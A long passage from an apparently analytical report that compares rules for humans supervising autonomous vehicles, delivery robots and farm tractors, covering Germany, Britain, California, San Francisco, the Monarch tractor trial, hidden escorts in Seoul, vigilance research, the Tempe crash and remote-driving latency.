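A technical supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously but must act when the vehicle signals. If the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that it cannot approve by itself, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, the supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the vehicle signals that its autonomous driving function must be switched off, the supervisor must switch it off without undue delay. If the vehicle has made a safe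 stop, the supervisor must contact any passengers and take whatever steps traffic safety requires. A vehicle that loses its connection must make a safe stop by itself.

This is a true takeover duty, with a named person, a trigger and a standard of speed. The speed standard is flexible, though, because "without undue delay" in German law means without culpable hesitation. A supervisor who answers a second vehicle late because they were busy with the first may not have hesitated culpably, and the statute does not specify how many vehicles one person can supervise. The question is then whether the company had enough staff on duty.

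The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance from Germany's federal transport ministry, governs remote driving. It is in force from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030 and covers cars, vans, buses and lorries, but not sidewalk robots or tractors. A Berlin car-sharing service plans to use remote driving to deliver rental cars to customers' doors, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

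The remote driver is legally the driver for as long as they control the car "or must control it" (in German, "oder ausführen muss"). The quoted words cover a case that the US statutes leave open. A remote driver who lets go of the wheel and looks at a phone is still responsible for the car, because they should have been steering it. They may not drive a second vehicle at the same time, and the vehicle's keeper, usually the company, must prevent this.

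The ordinance limits latency to 0.2 seconds, counting both the delay before an image appears on the driver's screen and the delay before a command reaches the car's brakes or steering. If the total rises above that, the system must work out a lower speed and display it, and the driver must slow down to it safely. The method is to hold constant the distance that the car covers during the delay:

lower speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured latency in seconds

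At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If latency rises to 0.25 seconds, the car must slow to 40 kilometres per hour to stay within that distance. If latency is still 0.25 seconds when the car reaches 40, the system recalculates from the new speed and gets 32. The car should therefore slow step by step towards a crawl if the connection stays slow.

The ordinance does not limit the driver's own reaction time, which is added to the 0.2 seconds. The driver must be able to see an estimate of the car's full stopping distance, which is the sum of the distances covered during the driver's reaction, the delay and the braking. A sidewalk robot at 11 miles per hour would cover about a metre in 0.2 seconds.

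If an essential connection breaks, the car must detect this and stop without endangering other road users. It should stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights, and nobody may resume remote driving until someone has found and fixed the cause. The car must also have a separate emergency braking system. These requirements are stricter than a rule that the car merely stop, since braking hard in the middle lane of a busy road would be unlikely to meet them.

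Germany's ordinance on remote driving also requires the driver to pass a breath test for alcohol before the shift, and the control station to check continuously that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat, the car makes a safe stop. If the driver seems inattentive, the station warns them, and the car stops if they do not respond. Under remote monitoring, by contrast, the robot keeps moving when the person supervising it stops paying attention. The control station can probably detect whether the driver's eyes are open and on the screen, but it is less clear that it can detect whether the driver has understood what they see.

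The driver must also be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper, have held the right licence continuously for three years, and meet the medical standards for carrying passengers. Both the driver and the control station must be in Germany. The training must cover the causes of latency and how to compensate for it, workload, situation awareness, and the nausea that video displays can cause. For a car or van, the screens must show at least 210 degrees of the view ahead, and the driver cannot switch off the sound from around the vehicle. The car may not exceed 80 kilometres per hour.

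Almost none of this would make sense for someone who supervises 20 delivery robots, which is partly why Germany has two regimes. A remote driver needs a continuous picture and only one vehicle to think about, while someone who approves occasional manoeuvres can manage with a good alert and enough time. The ordinance also requires each keeper to commission independent research on road safety, on how the work affects remote drivers, and on whether the requirements are appropriate. The final report is due after 36 months, before the ordinance expires.

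### Britain's distinction between near and far

In its 2023 advice on remote driving, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the British government on law reform, distinguished between driving within and beyond line of sight. A person who stands beside a car and parks it with a handheld control can see and hear its surroundings. The Commission was more worried about remote driving beyond line of sight, where the driver depends on a network and a screen. It recommended that the government prohibit driving beyond line of sight on public roads unless a safety driver was in the vehicle or the company had special permission. It also wanted to prohibit remote driving from abroad until international agreements made enforcement possible.

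The Commission proposed to hold remote drivers to the same standards as other drivers, but to make the company responsible for faults beyond the driver's control, such as a lost connection. Germany also requires the remote driver to be in the country, but it has no separate category for driving within sight. A person who drives the car while standing next to it is a remote driver under the ordinance because they are outside the car.

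The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed companies to have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it. This is a kind of takeover duty, but it falls on the company rather than the remote supervisor. The act leaves the details that matter most for remote supervision, such as staffing, to regulations and licences.

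### California lets the company propose the numbers

California's 2018 rules required manufacturers of driverless vehicles to certify that there was a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced those rules with longer ones on 28 April 2026, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026) described the changes as the most significant since driverless testing began.

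California DMV's new *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes three people who might help a vehicle in trouble. A test driver sits in the driver's seat and can take physical control at any time and respond immediately to a failure. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time from elsewhere. A remote assistant does not drive the vehicle, but gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts it to the need to stop safely. Only the definition of the test driver includes a standard for response speed.

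California's DMV rewrote both remote definitions to match SAE International's vocabulary after companies complained that the earlier drafts did not fit industry standards, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The definitions still leave some cases unclear, including the path-drawing that Colley and colleagues tested. California's definition of driving includes planning manoeuvres but excludes choosing destinations and waypoints. Somebody who draws a detailed path through road works is arguably planning a manoeuvre, which would make them a remote driver, while somebody who clicks on two points beyond the road works is probably still an assistant. The licences and training they need may therefore depend on which tool their employer's software offers.

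On triggers and speed, the state mostly asks the company to explain itself. An applicant must describe its "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the description must cover:

- what triggers a request for remote assistance, and the response times
- what data the assistant receives, and how they support situation awareness
- the average and maximum latency, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with it
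- how the company trains its remote drivers or assistants.

A company could state that its assistants respond within 20 seconds and that latency never exceeds half a second, then argue that its vehicles are safe within those limits. The DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it does not want to set a single standard because several recognised approaches to safety exist. This is defensible, since a vehicle that can wait safely for 20 seconds in any situation does not need an assistant who responds in two. But the system works only if DMV staff can recognise a weak argument even when it is made confidently, and if somebody later compares the promised response times with the real ones.

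The vehicle's own records may not be enough for that comparison. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which governs vehicles outside testing programmes, defines a data recorder that captures the status and operation of the vehicle's sensors for 30 seconds before a collision. That data would show what the car detected, but not necessarily whether a remote assistant had the video open.

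The testing rules also set qualification and training requirements for remote staff. A draft of the California DMV's deployment rules extended these requirements to the remote staff of vehicles in ordinary service, and the law that California's governor signed in September 2026 will add to them. All of these requirements concern road vehicles, so a company cannot assume that it may, or must, staff a sidewalk robot the same way.

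### The wait for an answer

The table shows how four of these regimes divide the work between the person and the machine. The first applies to machinery, including robots that meet the definition, and the others apply to road vehicles.

| Rules | Who must act | Trigger | How fast | Machines per person | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery | No duty on the supervisor | Alert about a danger | No time set | No limit | Machine must not operate without an active supervisory function |
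| Japan, driverless services | Supervisor under the permit | Faulty monitoring equipment, or an accident | Immediately | Three at Eiheiji | Supervisor must end the operation |
| Germany, technical supervision | Technical supervisor | Signal from the vehicle | Without undue delay | No limit in the act | Vehicle makes a safe stop |
| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | None needed, as the duty is continuous | Latency of 0.2 seconds, with no limit on reaction time | One | Vehicle makes a safe stop |

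None of the four laws gives the human supervisor a deadline in seconds. Germany's latency limit comes closest, but it applies to the equipment. Legislators may have had good reason to avoid a deadline, since a supervisor who must respond within five seconds may rush and approve a bad manoeuvre. But the lack of a deadline has consequences for a supervisor who is responsible for several machines.

Suppose a company runs 20 delivery robots in a European city in 2027, with one supervisor on call, and two robots send alerts at the same moment. One has stopped at a fence on a wide sidewalk. The other has stopped halfway across a road because its software cannot make sense of a cyclist. The EU regulation requires that both alerts reach the supervisor and that each machine accept an order to move to a safe position. It does not require the supervisor to open the second robot's alert first, or the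 company to have a colleague ready to take it. If the supervisor spends two minutes on the robot at the fence, the other waits in the road, and both machines may still comply.

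## What do line-of-sight rules require, and what do they achieve?

Line-of-sight rules are meant to ensure that someone is near the robot who could, for example, pull it out of the road if it stops, without waiting for a remote supervisor. San Francisco has such a rule for delivery robots, and Texas and New Hampshire have one for cargo robots that follow a person. California goes further and requires a human on board most moving farm machines. These rules specify distances, but only California's also requires the person to have a way of stopping the machine.

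### San Francisco: 30 feet, for testing only

An early draft of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) would have banned delivery robots from public sidewalks, making each trip a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in jail. By December 2017 the board, the city's legislature, had replaced the ban with a permit scheme for testing.

As of January 2026, the San Francisco Public Works Code still allows delivery robots on sidewalks only for research and development. Each company may test up to three robots, with no more than nine in the city at a time. The robots may not exceed 3 miles per hour, must make a warning noise, and must stay in districts zoned for production, design and repair. A human operator must remain within 30 feet (9.1 metres) of the robot throughout the test.

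The code does not define the person who must stay within 30 feet of the robot, or require them to watch it or carry anything that can stop it. An applicant must submit a manual that explains how to bring the robot to a full stop. The director of public works can also add conditions to a permit, so the city could require a stop button case by case. One person could accompany several robots, since someone standing midway between two robots 60 feet apart is within 30 feet of both. The director can prevent this by setting a minimum distance between robots.

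The 30-foot limit looks more like a compromise than a distance based on measurements. An earlier draft asked applicants for a plan to keep the robot within 15 feet of the person, and set the speed limit at 2 miles per hour. The final code raised both limits, which made it harder for the person to reach the robot in time. If the person strays beyond 30 feet, the company can face penalties of up to $1,000 a day, but the code protects the company's employees from criminal penalties. The company must also report collisions, malfunctions and complaints to the city every month, which may improve safety more than the distance limit does.

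### Texas and New Hampshire: 25 feet from the person it follows

The 25-foot (7.6-metre) rules apply to a robot that carries cargo behind or beside its user. The Texas Transportation Code requires this robot to stay within 25 feet of its operator while it is moving, and the operator must monitor or control it. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* bars the robot from sidewalks and crosswalks unless its owner remains within 25 feet. Read literally, this means a neighbour who borrows the robot cannot use it there without the owner nearby.

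The distance mostly describes how a follower robot works, because one that is much further away has lost the person it is following. Neither state sets a distance for delivery robots, which travel alone and may go up to 20 miles per hour on or beside a road. New Hampshire requires only that an operator monitor or control them. Because these two laws require proximity only for robots that would stay close to someone anyway, they are poor evidence that legislators thought proximity was necessary for safety.

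### California: a person at the controls

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety regulations requires all self-propelled farm equipment, when it moves under its own power, to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator is again a person, who may work from somewhere on the machine other than the driver's seat if the necessary controls are there. *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022), written for Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the regulations, traces the rule to about 1960 and its present wording to 1977.

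A narrow exception lets the person leave a machine that follows a furrow. The person must have a good view of the machine's course and of any employees nearby, and the brake, throttle and any steering must be within easy reach. The person must stay within 10 feet of the controls, with nothing to climb over, and the machine may not exceed 2 miles per hour. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 10 feet in about 2.2 seconds, during which the machine moves about two metres. This is the best designed of the proximity rules because it combines the distance limit with a speed limit, a view requirement and a means of stopping.

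Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, noted that the rule's text does not settle whether somebody who monitors a tractor on a laptop or phone is "stationed at the vehicular controls". Berg thought the rule clearly required a person on the machine. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the regulations, sided with Berg.

### The first petition and the Monarch trial

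In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a trade body, petitioned the board to let people supervise autonomous machines without being on board, as long as they followed the manufacturer's instructions. Cal/OSHA asked the association for an example of those instructions, the crops and tasks involved, and any injury data. According to *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2019), the association provided none of these, explaining that the data did not exist and that no working machine yet met the international design standard for automated farm machinery.

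Cal/OSHA also consulted Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis. He doubted the sensors would reliably protect a worker who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree, and said avoiding workers on foot "is not a solved problem". He thought the industry as a whole still needed human drivers on board its machines.

The board's staff wanted an advisory committee. Kernazitskas (2019), in *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Evaluation*, described GUSS, a Californian orchard sprayer with no driving position, and noted that one remote supervisor could oversee up to ten. He expected inspectors to struggle to apply section 3441(b) to such machines. The board denied the petition in May 2019.

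Cal/OSHA then sought evidence from a trial. In August 2021, after 19 months of negotiation, it granted a temporary experimental variance to Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of self-driving electric tractors. The variance let Monarch depart from section 3441(b) to test another way of protecting workers. It covered three tractors at two vineyards and limited them to 3.1 miles per hour. A tractor had to warn people 16 to 33 feet ahead of it, slow down for anyone closer than that, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet.

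A trained person had to ride on the tractor for the first 500 hours or the first year, whichever ended later. After that, the tractor could work with nobody aboard if a supervisor on the site had live video and could stop it remotely. The supervisor had to check the video at least twice an hour and whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. If the tractor failed to brake, the supervisor had to brake it.

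This takeover duty had an unusually clear trigger but left the supervisor very little time. A tractor at top speed that failed to brake for a worker 16 feet ahead would reach them in 3.5 seconds. The supervisor did not have to see the tractor directly, so Cal/OSHA was testing remote supervision from nearby, not a line-of-sight rule.

### A trial without workers

In December 2021, four months after Cal/OSHA approved the trial, Monarch petitioned the board to allow driverless tractors generally, under conditions based on the variance. Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation in which the tractors detected humans 40,498 times and injured nobody. Cal/OSHA thought this was too little data to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver.

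When Cal/OSHA staff visited on 17 February 2022, they also found that the trial was keeping workers out of the field where the tractors were running. The trial was meant to test whether a tractor could avoid people at work, which was impossible with no workers in the field. Cal/OSHA concluded that it would have to revise the terms of the variance.

Berg gives no reason for the workers' absence, but the variance gave Monarch a motive to keep them away. A close call, in which someone had to move quickly out of the tractor's path, would have stopped the company from advancing to the next stage. Putting more people near the tractors would have produced better evidence but made failure more likely.

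The 40,498 detections do not make up for this, because they leave out anyone the tractor failed to detect. Those failures are what a safety regulator most needs to know about, and Cal/OSHA would have learned of one only if somebody reported it.

By June 2022 Monarch had logged more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. That sounds reassuring, but a short trial with no accidents leaves a lot of uncertainty. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the highest rate that is compatible with none at all, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of hours:

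3 ÷ 1,300 hours ≈ one event every 430 hours

A tractor that worked 1,000 hours a year could cause two accidents or close calls a year and still fit Monarch's record. The calculation also assumes that workers reported every close call.

### The case for keeping a driver

Board members with union backgrounds doubted that workers would have reported close calls. Neither vineyard had union representation, and David Harrison, a construction union official, said that workers on such farms were the least likely to speak up about a serious hazard. David Thomas, the chair, who led another construction union, said that people whom an employer could dismiss at will would stay silent. Laura Stock, a public health researcher, agreed that the workers were probably afraid. If they were right, the absence of reported close calls may be due more to workers' fear of speaking up than to the tractor's safety.

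Farmworkers in California walk alongside tractors and trailers to harvest lettuce, broccoli and corn and to lay irrigation lines, and a tractor can crush them. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation argued that only a driver on the tractor at all times could guarantee safety. "Guarantee" is too strong, because drivers make mistakes too. But the federation had good reason to be cautious, because workers would suffer if the sensors failed, while much of the saving on wages would go to their employers.

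Chris Laszcz-Davis, one of the board's management representatives, replied that a remote supervisor would still have some control over the tractor. She also expected the technology to spread whether or not the board studied it. Farm groups argued that the rule endangers drivers by keeping them close to the machine. Drivers can die when a tractor rolls over, and spraying exposes them to pesticides. Monarch's petition attributed about a third of farm deaths to tractor accidents. This is a strong argument for removing the driver from a tractor that works alone, but it is weaker when a crew is working around the tractor.

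The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected the petition by four votes to three on 16 June 2022, according to *FWEDA*, a news item on Farms.com. The board's proposed decision described new rules as "premature" while the trial was running and directed staff to follow the trial's progress.

### Cal/OSHA's new position and the deadlock

In August 2024, Cal/OSHA's new chief, Debra Lee, dropped the agency's opposition to autonomous farm vehicles but advised the board to start with light, slow ones, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. The agency also clarified that growers could run driverless machines in fields without employees, because such fields are not workplaces under its jurisdiction. Rice Farming reported that this allowed the use of GUSS sprayers, which already worked without people nearby because of the chemicals. One person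 in a pickup truck beside the field monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop.

This helps growers who can clear a field of workers, but not those whose machines work among a harvest crew. It also cannot produce the missing evidence about safety around workers, because it applies only when no workers are present.

In November 2024 the board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee of manufacturers, growers, unions, worker advocates, regulators and engineers. The committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors, according to Agri-Pulse. Staff then offered the board four options:

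- allow only light, slow machines around people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- approve each machine before it goes on sale
- make no new rule for now.

The board's chair, Joe Alioto, said that it would not decide soon. It still had not decided by 31 August 2026, according to *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?* (Coryell, The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The board had given no notice of rulemaking, and none of its agendas since January had mentioned the subject. California therefore still requires a person at the controls when employees are nearby. Monarch was supposed to supply the evidence but may no longer be able to, since it laid off 97 workers in November 2025 and its variance was due to expire on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

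### Does the rule block its own evidence?

Michael Miiller, who represented California's winegrape growers on the committee, argues that the board set an impossible condition. He told The Mendocino Voice that the unions wanted data from Californian farms, but that growers cannot collect it under the existing law. He had raised the problem at the committee's first meeting, according to Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture*.

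The argument is right about ordinary farming, but it does not account for the variance that allowed Monarch to run driverless tractors at two working vineyards. That trial failed to produce the evidence because no one was working near the tractors. Federal regulations do not require a driver, so manufacturers could also have collected data in other states, but the committee's search suggests that nobody has collected much there either.

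However, a variance is a slow and narrow way to gather evidence. Monarch's took 19 months, which would be too long for many start-ups because they raise money on 18-month timelines, as the investor Connie Bowen told the board. Vougioukas, whose doubts had supported the first denial, criticised the variance in 2022 for covering only two sites. He argued that some kinds of accident appear only after many machines have worked for a long time in varied conditions, and that three tractors in two vineyards would probably never reveal them.

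Section 3441(b) therefore makes the evidence slow and expensive to collect, but not impossible. A better trial would use a farm with union representation, keep workers in the field, and have someone other than the manufacturer record near misses. That would answer much of the unions' criticism. Rob Carrion, who represented a union of heavy-equipment operators on the committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses, not for an end to the research. But such a trial would expose workers to the risk it was designed to measure.

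### What being close adds

A person near a robot can see beyond a camera's view, can hear a shout or a grinding implement, and does not depend on a network. They can also physically help, as someone beside the Coco robot in Miami could have done.

The Monarch variance shows how much Cal/OSHA valued physical presence even when it allowed supervision by video. Tractor operators had to learn first aid and how to free somebody pinned underneath. After an emergency stop, the remote supervisor had to speak to someone standing at the tractor before moving it again.

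A distance limit does not ensure that the person is attentive, or even that they can see the robot, since a parked van can hide a robot 20 feet away. A person working in the same field as a machine may not have it in sight either. Near Hopland, California, a person in the field controls six robots that treat vines with ultraviolet light after dark across 200 acres of vineyard, according to The Mendocino Voice. A square of that area would be about 900 metres on each side, so one person almost certainly cannot see all six.

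Even a nearby person also has little time to intervene. Under San Francisco's limits, a person 30 feet from a robot, walking at 1.4 metres per second, needs about 6.5 seconds to reach the robot's starting position. In that time, a robot moving at 3 miles per hour travels about 8.7 metres, enough to roll off the curb and across two lanes of traffic. If it is heading directly away, the person gains only about 6 centimetres on it every second and needs two and a half minutes to catch up. Running would be faster, but the robot would reach a child two metres in front of it in a second and a half.

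A nearby person without a handheld stop control therefore offers little protection against a moving robot, though they are useful once it has stopped. With a stop control, the robot keeps moving only while the person reacts and the robot brakes. Under a remote supervisor, latency adds a further delay. The table shows which rules require a handheld stop control.

| Rule | Distance | Top speed | Must the person watch? | Must the person be able to stop it? |
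|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, delivery robots under test | 30 feet | 3 mph | Not stated | Not stated |
| Texas, follower robots | 25 feet | 10 mph in pedestrian areas | Must monitor or control | Not stated |
| New Hampshire, follower robots | 25 feet | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| California, exception for furrow-guided machines | 10 feet from the controls | 2 mph | Must have a good view | Yes, with brake and throttle in easy reach |
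| Monarch variance, second stage | On site | 3.1 mph | By video, at alerts and twice an hour | Yes, remotely |

The Monarch tractors also had emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear. These would have been most useful to a bystander when someone else was in danger, because a worker the tractor had failed to detect would have had to walk up to it to press one.

### Escorts who stay out of sight

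Some companies use human escorts and prefer that the public not notice them. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent more than 120 hours over two weeks observing delivery robots in two districts of Seoul where the state supports long-running trials. Staff quietly followed the robots, usually in casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. They used smartphones and controllers to change routes, adjust speeds and deal with faults. When a robot reached a customer, its escort hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer had trouble collecting the order. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy".

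The escorts may not always have been there. A facility manager said he recognised a "test day" by the young man following the robot, which implies that the robot ran alone on other days. A shopkeeper described a robot that waited behind a parked bicycle until somebody moved the bicycle. Cheon and Shin studied labour rather than collisions, so their work cannot show how often an escort prevented an injury.

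These escorts had the handheld controls that San Francisco's code does not require, but a pedestrian who needs help cannot call on somebody who is pretending to be a passer-by. In Monarch's case, Cal/OSHA instead required signs at the field with contact details for a person who could quickly stop the tractor. Hidden escorts can also mislead a regulator, because a good safety record built up with somebody following each robot is poor evidence of how safe the robots would be alone.

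Escorts are expensive because each one usually covers a single robot. In an invented but plausible example, an escort who costs $20 an hour and follows a robot that makes two deliveries an hour adds $10 to each delivery. A remote supervisor who costs the same and oversees ten such robots adds $1. For the price of the escort, the company could pay a courier to carry the food. A permanent 30-foot rule would therefore leave delivery robots with little commercial purpose, although it costs a company much less during a short test. Farms can keep a person nearby at lower cost, because one person in a pickup truck can stay near several machines working in the same field.

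## Can a remote supervisor notice a problem and act in time?

A remote supervisor costs less per delivery than an escort, but can prevent an injury only by noticing the danger and getting a command to the robot in time. Noticing depends mainly on attention, which tends to fade when a machine rarely goes wrong. Acting in time depends on video and command delays, how long the supervisor takes to understand the scene, and how far the robot travels meanwhile.

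### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines on their screens. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular jumps. Their only task was to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour than during it.

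*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines the vigilance decrement as a falling likelihood of spotting rare but relevant events the longer a person watches. Psychologists disagree about whether the cause is fatigue or boredom that lets the mind wander. If it is fatigue, supervisors need shorter shifts and more breaks. Boredom would instead call for giving them more to do, though any extra task may take their eyes off the video.

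The events a supervisor is waiting for can be very rare. In 2019, Waymo's driverless test cars in California covered 1.45 million miles, and a human took over once every 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021). At an average of 30 miles per hour, someone watching one of these cars for 40 hours a week would wait about 11 weeks between takeovers. Such quiet stretches encourage automation complacency, the habit of not looking. Complacency grows with experience of a machine that works, unlike the vigilance decrement, a decline in attention that can set in within half an hour on a person's first day.

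Railways have long used devices meant to keep drivers alert, such as a pedal that the driver must hold down or a signal that they must acknowledge at intervals. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* notes that drivers' responses become so automatic that they can work these devices correctly even when their vigilance and situation awareness have deteriorated. If a control centre asked its supervisors to click a box every few minutes, it would probably get regular clicks even from those who were not watching.

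Removing distractions may help less than expected. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) put drivers in a simulated car that drove itself until it met either a pedestrian or a crash in the road. The drivers had to take over while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected how they controlled the car more than the extra tasks did, with longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians. But a conversation leaves the eyes free, so this result does not show that a supervisor can safely look at a phone.

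### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

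| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer left |

The phone was streaming a television show. The car approached at 45 miles per hour and hit the woman at 39, so it covered roughly 90 to 100 metres while the safety driver was looking down.

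The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It ruled out fatigue, drugs, alcohol and inexperience as factors. The safety driver had a direct view of the road, working pedals and no latency, and the car had been in autonomous mode for only about 19 minutes. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", although she chose to watch a show, while the lapses of Mackworth's participants were not a choice.

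The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and also blamed Uber, which had assessed the risks poorly and had no adequate measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A tablet interface had made monitoring simpler, but the NTSB concluded that removing the second person gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. A camera inside the car filmed the safety driver, but Uber rarely checked whether its staff were following procedures.

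The car's design made her attention even more important. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests. Uber's replacement system would not brake in an emergency just to soften an unavoidable crash, so it relied on the driver to act in the last 1.2 seconds.

If the safety driver had been in a control centre, she would have had a poorer view and some latency. She might also have been easier to supervise, since a manager can walk past a desk. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and began to monitor its drivers' attentiveness in real time. The crash shows that a line-of-sight rule can fail even when it puts a person in the right place, though a single crash cannot show how often safety drivers stop watching.

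### Experiments with people at screens

The most direct evidence on remote supervisors comes from simulations. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared the supervision of a driverless car with that of a drone. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England watched four camera views on three large monitors. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on theirs from different directions. They pressed a key when they felt ready, then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

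Participants used only the screens in some trials, only a vest in others, with the screens dark, and both in the rest. The vest vibrated at a point corresponding to each vehicle's direction. After every trial, participants rated their own situation awareness and workload.

Participants felt less aware and reported a higher workload with the drone than with the car. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, and the car from eight positions on one level. The vest raised awareness ratings without adding to workload. The average awareness score rose from 21.3 with the screens alone to 23.7 with the vest alone for the car, and from 16.0 to 21.5 for the drone.

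Oddly, people felt better informed with the screens off. The measure may explain this, because Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ratings of this kind followed people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. They don't report response times or how often participants identified the hazards correctly, so the vest may have made people better at locating hazards or only more confident. Participants could also take as long as they liked to answer, although the converging vehicles would have crossed the 50-metre gap in 3.3 seconds.

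A tone announced each hazard, which came soon after the trial began, and participants were expecting it. These are about the best conditions a supervisor could have. Colley and colleagues also kept their participants busy, with 30 requests for help in a session that averaged 80 minutes. The earlier simulator trial with ten automated trucks found problems with attention, trust and situation awareness, even though 11 of its 15 participants worked on developing automated or remotely operated vehicles.

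People also differ in where they look. Zhou and colleagues tracked the gaze of people watching two robots at once, with three cameras per robot. Participants shared some gaze patterns but differed in others. A screen layout that suits one supervisor may therefore lead another to miss something.

A more realistic experiment would have people watch an almost faultless fleet for full shifts over several weeks, then stage a failure that triggers no alert. It would be expensive, because each participant would begin to expect failures after one or two. Until somebody runs such an experiment, the simulations can show how quickly an attentive person responds, but not how often a real supervisor would be paying attention.

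### Latency

Even a supervisor who is looking at the right screen sees events after a short delay. Engineers measure this delay from the camera's lens to the supervisor's monitor. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) describes a simple way to do this by flashing a light in front of the camera and timing how long it takes to appear on the monitor. Most readings were between 150 and 160 milliseconds. A 5G link adds about 18 to 20 milliseconds, for a total of just under 200 milliseconds. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), 100 readings averaged 202 milliseconds and some exceeded 300, though each could be off by about 50.

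The command also takes time to reach the vehicle and take effect. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports field tests on a 5G network. The video took 193 milliseconds on average, and the vehicle took another 306 milliseconds to respond to a steering command, for a total of about half a second.

The network accounted for only about 25 milliseconds of this delay. The vehicle's own controller and steering took an estimated 270 milliseconds to act, by far the largest part. A faster network would therefore make little difference to that vehicle. Even without those 270 milliseconds, the system would slightly exceed the 0.2 seconds that Germany allows for remote driving.

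All three sets of measurements come from road vehicles with a working connection. A sidewalk robot may respond faster because it is lighter, while a tractor in a field with poor coverage may lose its video altogether.

Latency matters most in remote driving, where a driver who responds to an old picture can overcorrect. Mutzenich and colleagues cite a telecommunications company's claim that an image is too old to be useful after 50 milliseconds. None of the three systems meets that standard. However, it is stricter than a slow robot needs, because a robot travelling at 3 miles per hour moves only 27 centimetres in 0.2 seconds.

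### Time to understand the scene

People take longer to respond than the equipment does. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of many experiments, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds for drivers inside a car. The averages of the individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers tend to respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are doing a demanding secondary task. In four vehicle manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, each manufacturer's average was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

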